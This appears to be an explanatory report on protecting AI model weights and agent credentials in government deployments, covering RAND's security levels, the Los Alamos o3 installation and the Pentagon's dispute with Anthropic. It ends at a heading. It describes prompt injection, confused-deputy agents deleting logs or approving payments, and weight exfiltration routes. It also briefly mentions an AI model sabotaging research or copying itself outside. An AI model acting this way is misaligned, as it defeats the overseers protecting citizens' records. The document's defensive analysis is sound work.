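# Security of model weights and agent credentials inside government deployments

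## What a government AI deployment has to protect

Government agencies use artificial intelligence to read letters, summarise case files and answer the public, and some now let AI systems look up citizens' records and act on what they find. These agencies need to protect two things. The first is the model itself, which is stored in files that an attacker could copy and run anywhere. The second is whatever the model can reach through the agency's systems, including tax returns, benefit claims, medical notes and the accounts that give access to them. An attacker who takes over those accounts can read or change records, often without touching the model.

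Most of the weaknesses, such as stolen passwords, dishonest staff and tampered software, affected government systems before AI. AI adds programs that have their own access, take instructions in ordinary language, and cannot reliably tell those instructions from other text they process.

### How much AI governments report

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, requires US federal agencies to list their AI uses every year, with limited exceptions, under its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026). OMB collects the lists, and the government publishes a yearly count. The 2025 inventory holds 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the growth at nearly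 70%. The percentages differ because they start from different totals. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives the 2024 total as 2,133.

Neither rate reflects adoption alone. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the reporting had changed and the agency's actual use had changed little, if at all. Many entries are also only plans. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 uses that agencies had deployed or were piloting.

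These totals do not count agents separately. An agent is an AI model connected to tools and data so that it can take actions as well as answer questions, and the inventory mixes agents with chatbots, predictive models and satellite software. The closest official figures are older and cover generative AI, the kind that produces text or images and that most agents are built on. GAO, Congress's audit office, reports in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) that uses of generative AI at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

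Some named systems give a better idea of what agents do with records:

- The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), began using agents in November 2025. According to Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025), it chose Salesforce's Agentforce for its lawyers, its appeals office and its taxpayer advocates, to summarise and search cases. A Salesforce executive said the agents may not make final decisions or pay out money.
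- A year later the IRS was piloting an agent for possible fraud cases. As Bracken (2026), in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*, reported, it would read a taxpayer's reply, summarise it, build the case and hand it to an employee to decide. The official in charge gave no deployment date.
- In Ukraine, the agent inside the government's Diia app issues residence records and takes payment of traffic fines. The digital ministry counted 3 million users in the first month after the launch in May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month*. By September the app also covered credit histories, as 24 Канал's *От цифрового к агентивному государству* (2026) describes.

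The IRS tools prepare work for an employee, while Diia's agent completes a transaction for the citizen. Both need access to personal records, which is hard to reconcile with official advice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". When an agent summarises letters for a tax agency, leaving the decision to an employee reduces the risk of wrong decisions. It does little for confidentiality, because the agent has already read the letters by the time the employee sees the summary.

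### One request, step by step

Suppose a caseworker at a benefits agency asks an AI agent why a claimant's payments have stopped. The parts of this deployment are typical.

The caseworker first signs in with a credential, which is anything a person or program presents to prove who it is or what it may do, such as a password or a key. The sign-in service then issues a token, a usually short-lived digital pass that lets its holder use a service without signing in again. The sign-in service signs each token with a signing key, and the agency's other systems accept the token because its signature is valid. Anyone who holds the signing key can forge tokens for any user, so the key is far more valuable to an attacker than one caseworker's password.

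The question then goes to the model. Its weights, the numbers learned in training, hold all of its abilities, and a server has to load them into memory before the model can produce anything. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's limits. The model only generates text, in this case a short plan to fetch the claimant's record, check the payment history and draft an explanation. Software around the model turns the plan into database queries.

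The agent also needs a credential to fetch the record. The designer can give it a permanent key that opens the whole claims database, or have it obtain a token that covers only this caseworker and this claimant and expires when the job ends. The permanent key is easier to set up, but the token follows least privilege, the principle of giving each person or program only the access its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners observe that organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage, and that thieves benefit when an organisation shares keys among several agents or never changes them.

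Next the database decides whether to answer. Under zero trust, a security design that trusts no request just because of where it comes from, the database checks every request, including those from inside the agency's own network. It checks who is asking, for which claimant, and whether the permission still holds. The five countries' guidance includes a scenario in which this fails. An organisation checks a customer-support agent's permissions only at start-up. An attacker then takes over an outside scheduling component, and the agent goes on using the old approval to reach account functions that should have required a fresh check.

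The returned record may include a letter from the claimant, which the model receives as text in the same stream as the caseworker's question. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. Filters on incoming text help, but according to the agencies' guidance, input controls give only partial protection.

Injected instructions matter most when the agent has more access than the person who wrote them. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that uses its own access on behalf of someone who lacks it. In the guidance's example, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad rights over finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments without setting off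 an alarm.

Last, the system writes a log entry with the time, the account, the record and the action. If the agent works under one permanent account of its own, the entry may show only that the agent opened the file, and an investigator has to work out who asked. The procurement example has the same problem, because the log looked normal when a trusted identity carried out each action. The agencies therefore advise operators to keep agents from writing to the logs and to require a person's approval before any log is deleted.

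### Where the model runs

The same request can run on very different machines, and the choice of machine determines who could copy the model weights and who could forge a credential. The deployment has to protect the signing key, the keys that encrypt stored records, and the key the agency's software uses to call the model.

| Arrangement | Where the weights sit | Who holds the keys |
|---|---|---|
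| The vendor's ordinary cloud | On servers of the vendor or its cloud partner, which serve many customers | The vendor or its partner holds the service's signing and encryption keys; the agency holds the key for calling the model |
| A government-only cloud region | On servers that a cloud company reserves for government customers | Usually the cloud company, through screened staff; agencies can often keep the encryption keys for their own records |
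| On-premises | On the agency's own machines | The agency's administrators |

In the ordinary cloud, an agency never holds the weights, so it cannot lose them. But it sends its questions, and whatever records the agent retrieves, to someone else's computers. If it also rents its sign-in service from a cloud company, as many organisations do, that company's signing key can be used to open the agency's files. This arrangement also lets the vendor watch for misuse, repair faults quickly and cut off a stolen account.

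A government-only region reduces the number of people and customers near the data, but the agency still relies on the cloud company to guard its signing keys and detect intruders.

On-premises deployment, which means running a model on the customer's own machines, lets an agency keep its records in the building and add an air gap, which separates its network from the internet and other networks. But it also puts a copy of the weights in the building. The vendor typically can no longer see how people use the model, and it cannot switch off a copy that someone has carried away. Encryption protects the weights if someone steals the disk, but the server has to decrypt them to run the model, so on ordinary hardware a person with full control of that server can in principle reach them. How strong the protection needs to be depends on the attacker, and RAND, an American research organisation, grades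 defences for weights in five levels on that basis. If the developer has published the weights, the agency does not need to keep them secret, but it does have to worry about whether someone altered the files before they arrived.

### Four threats

Someone who steals the weights has a copy of the model and can strip out its safeguards. The theft may not directly harm the people in the agency's files, since the weights do not normally contain the claims database. It could expose some of their data if the agency has trained the model further on its own records, because models can reproduce pieces of their training data. The loss is also permanent, because nobody can recall a copied file, whereas an agency can cancel a stolen password within minutes.

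Someone who misuses an agent's credentials can see or alter records. Altered records may do more harm to an individual than leaked ones, because a changed bank account diverts a pension and a changed income figure can end a benefit. The IRS official who described the fraud pilot told Bracken that the agency faces about a billion unauthorised attempts a month to obtain information.

An insider is a person who misuses access that an organisation properly granted. Depending on their job, insiders can threaten the weights, the records or the agent, and an over-privileged agent lets them do more than their own access allows. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a patching agent with broad rights over company devices. In their example, an insider outside the privileged IT group makes a routine update request and also asks the agent to delete firewall logs. The agent does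 both because its own permissions allow it and nothing checks the permissions of the person asking.

Supply-chain compromise means reaching a target through software, hardware or services that it obtains from others. Agencies are highly exposed to this risk. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors had a part in 72% of the fully deployed uses for which agencies disclosed who did the development. Microsoft's Copilot accounts for 102 entries in the federal inventory of AI uses, by Government Executive's count, so a fault at one supplier could reach many agencies at once. A compromised tool can also feed instructions back to the model, letting an outsider control what the agent does while it keeps running under the agency's name.

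Real intrusions cross these lines. A supplier's weakness may yield a credential, which then opens a database.

### What stays out of public view

It is hard to tell how often any of this happens. The inventory leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other agencies' national security uses. Brookings points out that it also omits the AI work of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The uses it does list included 445 "high-impact" ones in 2025, meaning that AI output is the principal basis for a consequential decision. OMB applies its strictest rules to these. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of them, including summaries of clinical data. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about risk.

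The label could exclude an agent that only gathers files for a caseworker, even if it has the same access as an agent that decides claims. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision when a person also takes part.

Auditors have found similar gaps. The Treasury's tax inspector general examined five IRS uses of AI and found no testing documents for four of them (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). IRS staff said they had checked the data but had not made documenting the checks a priority. The agency accepted the recommendation to standardise and document them.

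Breaches are harder to count than uses because governments classify some and victims never notice others. Known cases are therefore a minimum. Thefts of weights are probably the most undercounted, since copying a file leaves the original in place and working.

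## RAND's five security levels for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five categories and describes a level of security to match each one. It addresses the companies that develop the most capable models, so government agencies appear mainly as customers that might hold a copy of the weights.

RAND concentrated on the weights because stealing them saves a thief nearly all the expense of building a model. It cites one estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million, while running a model of that kind cost less than a cent per thousand words. Weights are also easier to guard than the ideas behind a model. An engineer can memorize an idea, but the weights take up terabytes, and few people who use a model need to read them. Even so, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two.

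### How RAND scored the attacks

The researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six were government information security specialists, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI companies, and two specialised in insider threats. The researchers also drew on academic papers, government guidance and accounts of past breaches. The levels therefore rest largely on professional judgement, and nearly half of the experts interviewed worked for companies that would have to pay for the controls.

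RAND grades attack operations rather than the organisations behind them, because the same state can run a cheap campaign against thousands of targets while spending years on a single one. It calls these grades operational capacity (OC) levels and gives each an approximate upper limit.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited skills | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
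| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders, who have less money and skill but start with access |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Routine work of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
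| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The researchers then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at weights, in nine groups. Attackers can run unauthorised code, steal or crack credentials, undermine the access control system, or bypass it, for instance through a forgotten copy. They can exploit weaknesses specific to AI, reach into isolated networks or eavesdrop, enter buildings, go through suppliers, and recruit or coerce people. For most vectors, RAND found evidence of real attacks. Where no public evidence existed, it accepted the word of several experts, or a majority view that a new method was likely to work.

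For each vector, the experts judged how likely each category of attacker was to succeed, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each point covers 20 percentage points, from a chance of up to 20% at 1 to more than 80% at 5. The scores apply to one operation against an average technology company with only basic defences. Success means getting closer to the weights, even if the attacker still needs other attacks to reach them. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. RAND combined their views through rounds of comments and in-person workshops, and discarded any claim that known cases contradicted. It presents the published scores as rough centres of opinion rather than calculated averages.

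One rule connects the scores to the security levels: a defence enters at the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1.

In a side-channel attack, a spy learns secrets from what a machine gives off, such as radio emissions. RAND scores this vector 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5. OC4 is the lowest category to score above 1, so defences should begin at SL4, and RAND's list of controls does introduce them there. At SL4 an organisation keeps the machines that hold weights away from windows, thin shared walls and untrusted devices. At SL5, where the attackers' chance of success rises to between 40% and 60%, it also adds noise and time delays to the machines' outside connections. An agency that worries only about criminals can skip both sets of controls.

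Nine of the 38 attack vectors score 1 for the three weaker categories of attacker and higher for at least one of the state categories, although RAND counts eight in its text. They include armed break-ins and placing a trained spy as a job candidate. Defending against these nine accounts for much of the difference in cost between SL3 and the two levels above it.

The rule has a weakness, because a score of 1 can still mean nearly a one-in-five chance of success. Ten independent attempts, each with a one-in-ten chance, would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the odds but does not adjust the cut-off for them. RAND also did not apply the rule strictly. Prompt-triggered code execution, in which text fed to a model leads the surrounding system to run an attacker's program, scores 2 even for amateurs, so under the rule a defence belongs at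 SL1. But RAND's SL1 list has no control aimed at the model itself. The first ones appear at SL2, and RAND considers them less reliable than its other measures.

### What an organisation does at each level

The levels are cumulative, so an organisation at SL3 has also put in place everything from SL1 and SL2.

A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateurs. The organisation encrypts the weights, logs who opens them, requires staff to sign in with a password and a second factor, and installs software updates within about two weeks. Much of this comes with any modern cloud service. RAND considers SL1 insufficient against all but the most trivial attackers.

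SL2 should stop most professional attackers who are looking for an easy target. The weights stay on servers and off laptops, staff use physical security keys to reach them, and an outside firm tests the defences. Few of these measures are unusual. RAND's main concern at this level is whether the organisation applies them everywhere, since one neglected email system can make the rest ineffective.

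SL3 is designed to defend against criminal syndicates and insiders, and the organisation has to assume that an attacker is already inside. Even authorised staff cannot read the weights directly and must work through software that makes copying hard. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code. The organisation stores the weights in a few central places, on machines it shares with nobody else.

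SL4 should thwart most of the routine operations of leading intelligence agencies. At this level, RAND wants hardware rather than software to enforce the critical rules. Hardware limits how much data can leave the protected machines, and monitoring logs go to equipment that physically prevents editing. Phones and laptops are not allowed in the area. RAND also wants a security team of about 100 people with the power to overrule product managers.

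RAND says a system at the lower levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of the top operations of the most capable states. At SL5, the weights are kept on a completely isolated network or inside sealed hardware that cannot output them. Nobody works on the system alone, and armed guards protect it at all times. If someone loses an encryption key, the data cannot be recovered, because a recovery route would give attackers another way in.

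### How the levels relate to government standards

RAND ties its levels to several benchmarks that US agencies already use. One is the zero trust maturity scale from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies defend their networks. The right-hand column gives the number of independent layers of defence that RAND recommends, each of which should hold even if all the others fail.

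| Level | CISA zero trust stage, at least | Other government yardstick | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Traditional | None | Not specified |
| SL2 | Initial | Federal guidelines for secure software development | Not specified |
| SL3 | Advanced | Rules for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information | 2 |
| SL4 | Optimal | FedRAMP High | 4 |
| SL5 | Optimal, carried over from SL4 | Protection equivalent to Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information | 8 |

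An agency can use these pairings only to rule out a level. If its networks are at CISA's Initial stage, it does not meet the SL3 benchmark, whatever else it has bought. Reaching the Advanced stage satisfies only one of dozens of SL3 items.

At SL4, RAND asks for controls as strong as FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline in the US government's programme for assessing cloud services, but does not require the certificate. A cloud service that has the certificate may still lack SL4's limits on output, ban on phones and specialised hardware. RAND doubts that a standard cloud service can reach SL4, since the customer's machines need at least a room of their own. At SL3, a government-only cloud region meets the requirement for a network dedicated to sensitive data, but the agency must also avoid sharing the machines with other organisations.

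SL5 calls for protection equivalent to what the US government gives Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, which is intelligence that only specially cleared people may see, and only in specially built rooms. The operator would follow the government's specifications for those rooms but would not need official accreditation.

### Why insiders start at SL3

RAND leaves insiders out of SL2 but calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Its scores for bribing or persuading an employee to cooperate, which are 1 for OC1 and OC2 and 4 for OC3, partly explain the omission. A lone hacker with $10,000 and a few weeks will probably not recruit an engineer, but a syndicate with $1 million and several months has a 60% to 80% chance of getting useful help.

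RAND puts employees who steal alone and criminal syndicates together in OC3 because defending against them costs about the same, even though the employees have far less money and skill and the defenses overlap only in part. The SL3 list therefore combines measures against both. Some controls work against both, since an outsider who has taken over an employee's laptop looks to the system like that employee.

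The most direct of these controls is to limit how many people can access the weights. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights under an output limit, 50 work with them freely on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. People with access go through extensive screening every six months, and all staff learn how to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed something wrong before the arrest.

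An agency that stops at SL2 thus has little assurance against its own administrators, or against contractors' staff who hold the same access.

### When the customer holds the copy

On-premises deployment is one of five settings that RAND considered, along with training, research, the developer's internal use and public access over the internet. RAND discusses it only briefly and gives it no benchmark of its own. Two of the general rules are hard to apply to it because they restrict third parties, and an agency is a third party to the developer. SL3 bars third-party services from accessing the weights, and SL4 bars any third party from accessing the weights or the machines that hold them. Read literally, the SL4 rule forbids a developer from putting ordinary weight files on an agency's server.

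RAND proposes sealed devices for holding model weights only at SL5. They are modelled on hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant boxes that let an organisation use a secret key without anyone being able to read it. The weights would stay inside the device, and the agency would send in questions and receive answers. RAND expects all working deployments at SL5, including on-premises ones, to need such devices. In 2024 it knew of none, and it left open how they would exchange data quickly enough to run a large model together.

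A partial substitute is confidential computing, in which the processor decrypts data only inside a protected area and runs only approved code there. An administrator who controls the rest of the server then cannot simply read the weights from memory. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly on its value, but in mid-2024 the versions for AI chips were not ready for everyday use and did not protect against physical attack. The lack of physical protection is serious for a developer whose customer keeps the machine in its own building.

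The gap had not closed two years later. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor for part of their protection, and that commercial suppliers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, disagreed on details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

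Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Published cases therefore tend to understate the threat from states, and the experts cannot show their evidence. The experts also disagreed most about measures that would slow research or harm a company's culture. RAND looked for reasonable compromises, so its SL4 and SL5 lists deserve less confidence than the lower ones.

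Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND proposed changing the kind of access people have, so that more of them can work with a model without being able to copy it.

That answer depends on limiting how much data can leave, which was hotly disputed. Supporters said output limits were an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work, while opponents said they were ineffective and would do that work serious harm. RAND's figures partly support both sides.

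One version of SL3 gives each approved researcher an allowance of 1 gigabyte of output a month, across perhaps 50 accounts. A single researcher copying a 1-terabyte model at that rate would need more than 80 years. RAND also advises operators to assume that the valuable part of a model is at most a tenth of its stored size, since a compressed copy can work nearly as well. That cuts the time to about eight years, or two months for an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts. A cap on total output would prevent this, and RAND suggests less than 1% of the model's size per year. For a 1-terabyte model, even one researcher's allowance exceeds that cap, so an operator would have to give the cap priority over the individual allowances.

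At SL4, the hardware might limit total output from the protected machines to 5% of the model's size per year, or 50 gigabytes for a 1-terabyte model. At 300 words, or about 2 kilobytes, per answer, that allows about 25 million answers a year. The limit would hardly affect an agency whose own staff use the model, but it would constrain a national service. Ukraine's Diia agent had 3 million users in its first month, and the limit would allow each of them about eight answers a year.

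### What RAND left out

RAND's 38 attack vectors all concern the theft of weights, so they leave out much of what could go wrong in a government deployment. RAND covers prompt injection only where it leads the system to run an attacker's code. If malicious instructions in a letter cause an agent to send a claimant's file to the wrong address, no weights are stolen, and this could happen at an agency that meets SL4. RAND's scope also excludes misuse of a model through a valid account.

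RAND also excludes tampering, including the poisoning of training data, although some of its controls help protect a model's integrity. At SL3, for example, operators regularly compare their security software with a protected master copy. The exclusion of tampering matters most for agencies that run models with published weights. RAND's levels do not apply to such models, and RAND did not study how an agency can tell whether the files are genuine.

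RAND also considered only what AI companies can do, not what governments should do, although it concluded that SL5 would probably need help from the national security community. It modeled state attackers as foreign and working in secret. It noted that companies would have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services use state power domestically.

### Progress towards SL5 since 2024

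RAND said in 2024 that achieving SL5 was not yet possible, particularly because no one could protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states. It estimated that developing and installing the missing security measures might take five years. Nothing published since shows that anyone has reached SL5.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues wrote version 0.1 of its draft SL5 standard, dated March 2026, as a supplement to the catalogue of security controls that US agencies already follow. The draft covers only what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

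Its core is an air-gapped network containing smaller zones, called weight enclaves, which hold the machines that read the weights directly. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that the operator has tested and signed. A physical limit on the enclave's connections should keep the weights in even if every other defence fails, so moving large amounts of data to another site means carrying encrypted disks there. Staff enter the secure area in pairs, and the racks that hold the most sensitive machines have shielding against radio emissions.

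The draft also covers tampering and attacks hidden in incoming data, which are outside RAND's scope. Under the draft, all outside data is screened in a separate area before it reaches internal systems. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They also count an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems as a kind of insider, but they have not yet written measures specific to it.

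The draft leaves two other large questions open: whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attack by a state, and whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. Intelligence agencies have a head start on vetting, since the draft borrows its secure rooms and disclosure forms from the US government. They have no head start on chips, which they mostly buy from the same suppliers as everyone else. The draft's network is for development, training and internal use, so it would not suit an assistant that answers the public over the internet.

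RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to the techniques that make AI systems better. It lists 44 attack vectors and proposes five "insight security levels". A few lines of code or a short conversation can give such a technique away, so limits on data leaving a building do little good. The main defence is compartmentalisation, or splitting knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight. At the top two levels, that could require isolated facilities and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. These levels concern developers far more than agencies, which rarely hold such secrets, although a copy of the weights may reveal something about a model's design.

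How well developers protect weights today is harder to establish. In 2024 RAND named eight urgent priorities, including keeping the weights in a few monitored places, letting fewer people reach them and running insider threat programmes. It judged most of these achievable within about a year, and found that leading companies had not yet fully carried them out. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart, the first author of the SL5 draft, cautioned that the companies' current position is "not publicly stated anywhere". She said weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though she expected companies to move them into data centres. By RAND's criteria, a company that allows weights on such machines has not reached SL2.

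## Los Alamos and the Pentagon: who controls the weights a government runs

When a developer gives a government a copy of its weights, it has to trust the government to guard them, and the government has to trust the developer to supply a model with nothing harmful hidden in it. In 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons, became responsible for guarding a copy of OpenAI's o3 model. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared another developer, Anthropic, a security risk to the military systems that used its Claude models. Anthropic sued, and the lawsuits produced unusually detailed public evidence about how much control a supplier has over a model after delivery.

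### How o3 reached Los Alamos

OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced the agreement on 30 January 2025. Working with Microsoft, OpenAI planned to install o1 or another of its o-series reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) added that Venado would move to a classified network, where researchers from the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it.

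According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026), people from OpenAI brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed guards. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that the model was running on the Venado supercomputer for national security research, including the study of how plutonium ages. Scientists type their questions at desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT.

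Accounts differ on when Venado joined the classified network. The laboratory's August announcement puts the move "earlier this year", while Vox dates it to August. If Vox is right, the weights spent about three months on a machine that scientists were still using for general research, with whatever connections that research needed.

The announcements leave a larger gap on custody. NNSA (2025), the federal agency that oversees the three laboratories, issued its own version of the August announcement, which adds nothing on this point to the laboratory's. None of the announcements covers whether OpenAI encrypted the disks in the briefcases, who holds the keys, whether the laboratory's administrators can open the weight files, how many copies exist, or who must eventually destroy them. There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, but outsiders cannot judge how well the laboratory protects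 the model.

The public accounts also mention only one delivery, and a model on an isolated machine stays the same until someone brings a replacement. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before the August announcement, so o3 was already out of date when the laboratory presented it as the latest.

### What official guidance asks of a customer

In April 2024, nine months before the agreement, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. It advises customers in this position, which run an AI system developed by someone else on their own premises or in a private cloud.

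The agencies advise these organisations to isolate stored weights "aggressively", for example in a protected vault, a separate restricted zone of the network or a hardware security module. They also recommend hardening every interface that gives software access to the weights, and switching off any communication hardware the machines do not need. Los Alamos's use of a classified network is in keeping with this advice, but a restricted zone is meant to protect the files from people and programs already on the network. It is not public whether Venado has one.

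The agencies also advise customers to inspect a new model in a secure area before using it, and to use digital signatures and checksums to confirm where the files came from and that nobody has altered them. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file does. They recommend evaluating each new version in full before putting it into service.

These checks protect against tampering with the files in transit. They do little against a developer who trained something harmful into the model, because a valid signature proves only that the file is the one the developer sent. The advice is also voluntary and, unlike RAND's security levels, does not match defences to particular attackers, so a small agency and a nuclear weapons laboratory receive the same list.

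### What an air gap stops

Vox describes the laboratory's computers as a closed system with no connection to the wider internet. This air gap prevents the most common form of theft, because a hacker abroad cannot log in with a stolen password and malware on the machines cannot send the weights out over the internet. It also prevents OpenAI from connecting to the computers remotely.

An air gap does not stop what people carry across it. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and was discovered in 2010, probably reached the isolated plant on USB drives. That year, Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents she had copied from classified networks. Weights are much larger than documents, which slows a thief who has to send them through a narrow connection, but hardly slows an administrator with a drive. If a few briefcases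 were enough to bring o3 in, they would also be enough to take it out, and drives that hold several terabytes now fit in a pocket.

Researchers at three laboratories in two states use Venado over the network, although most of them only need to send questions and receive answers. The administrators who maintain the machine are therefore best placed to copy the weights, and RAND's limits on how many people may do so would apply mainly to them.

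An air gap also does not control who sees what inside the network. The Los Alamos network holds, among other data, records from more than 1,000 nuclear tests. If the system became a confused deputy, it could reveal one project's secrets to someone cleared only for another.

According to Vox, the move that isolated Venado also cut off a number of scientific projects, which was one big reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers for 2026, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science. If OpenAI's models go onto those machines too, the laboratory will have more copies to guard.

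### Two leaks by people with permission

An earlier leak shows how weights can escape once a developer shares them. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and offered the files to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but people had already spread them through file-sharing networks. At two bytes per weight, the largest version took up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card.

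The second leak came from a customer of the French developer Mistral. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and testers noticed that it performed unusually well. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee at one of the company's early-access customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a leak but cannot recover the file.

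Neither leak appears to have required breaking into the developer's systems. The developer had chosen the recipients and set conditions, which one recipient ignored. Los Alamos has far stronger protections, including security clearances, physical guards and the threat of prison, so these cases do not predict a leak there. They do suggest that a licence or a contract is weak protection by itself, and that the risk grows with the number of recipients. Such leaks are also the easiest to notice, because the people responsible published the files, whereas a spy would keep the theft secret.

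### How the Pentagon came to distrust its supplier

The Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic was not about theft. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 it ran Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security users, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Military counterintelligence officials granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

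Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

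On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation on social media. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two separate laws.

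| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Passed after a 2010 Senate report on attacks through suppliers | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person", as the appeals court read it |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | The same acts, plus extracting data or "otherwise manipulate" |
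| What the Secretary can protect | The Pentagon's national security systems | Software and other information technology that the Pentagon buys or uses |
| Court that heard the challenge | US District Court, Northern District of California | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
| Result | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The judges upheld it, 2 to 1, on 25 September 2026 |

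Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the appeals court in April, argues that Congress passed the 2018 law with hostile foreign suppliers in mind. The Senate committee's examples were the Russian security software company Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. Anthropic knew of no earlier public use of section 4713. The government's only known action under the wider 2018 law was against a Swiss company with links to the Kremlin.

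### Could Anthropic alter or switch off Claude?

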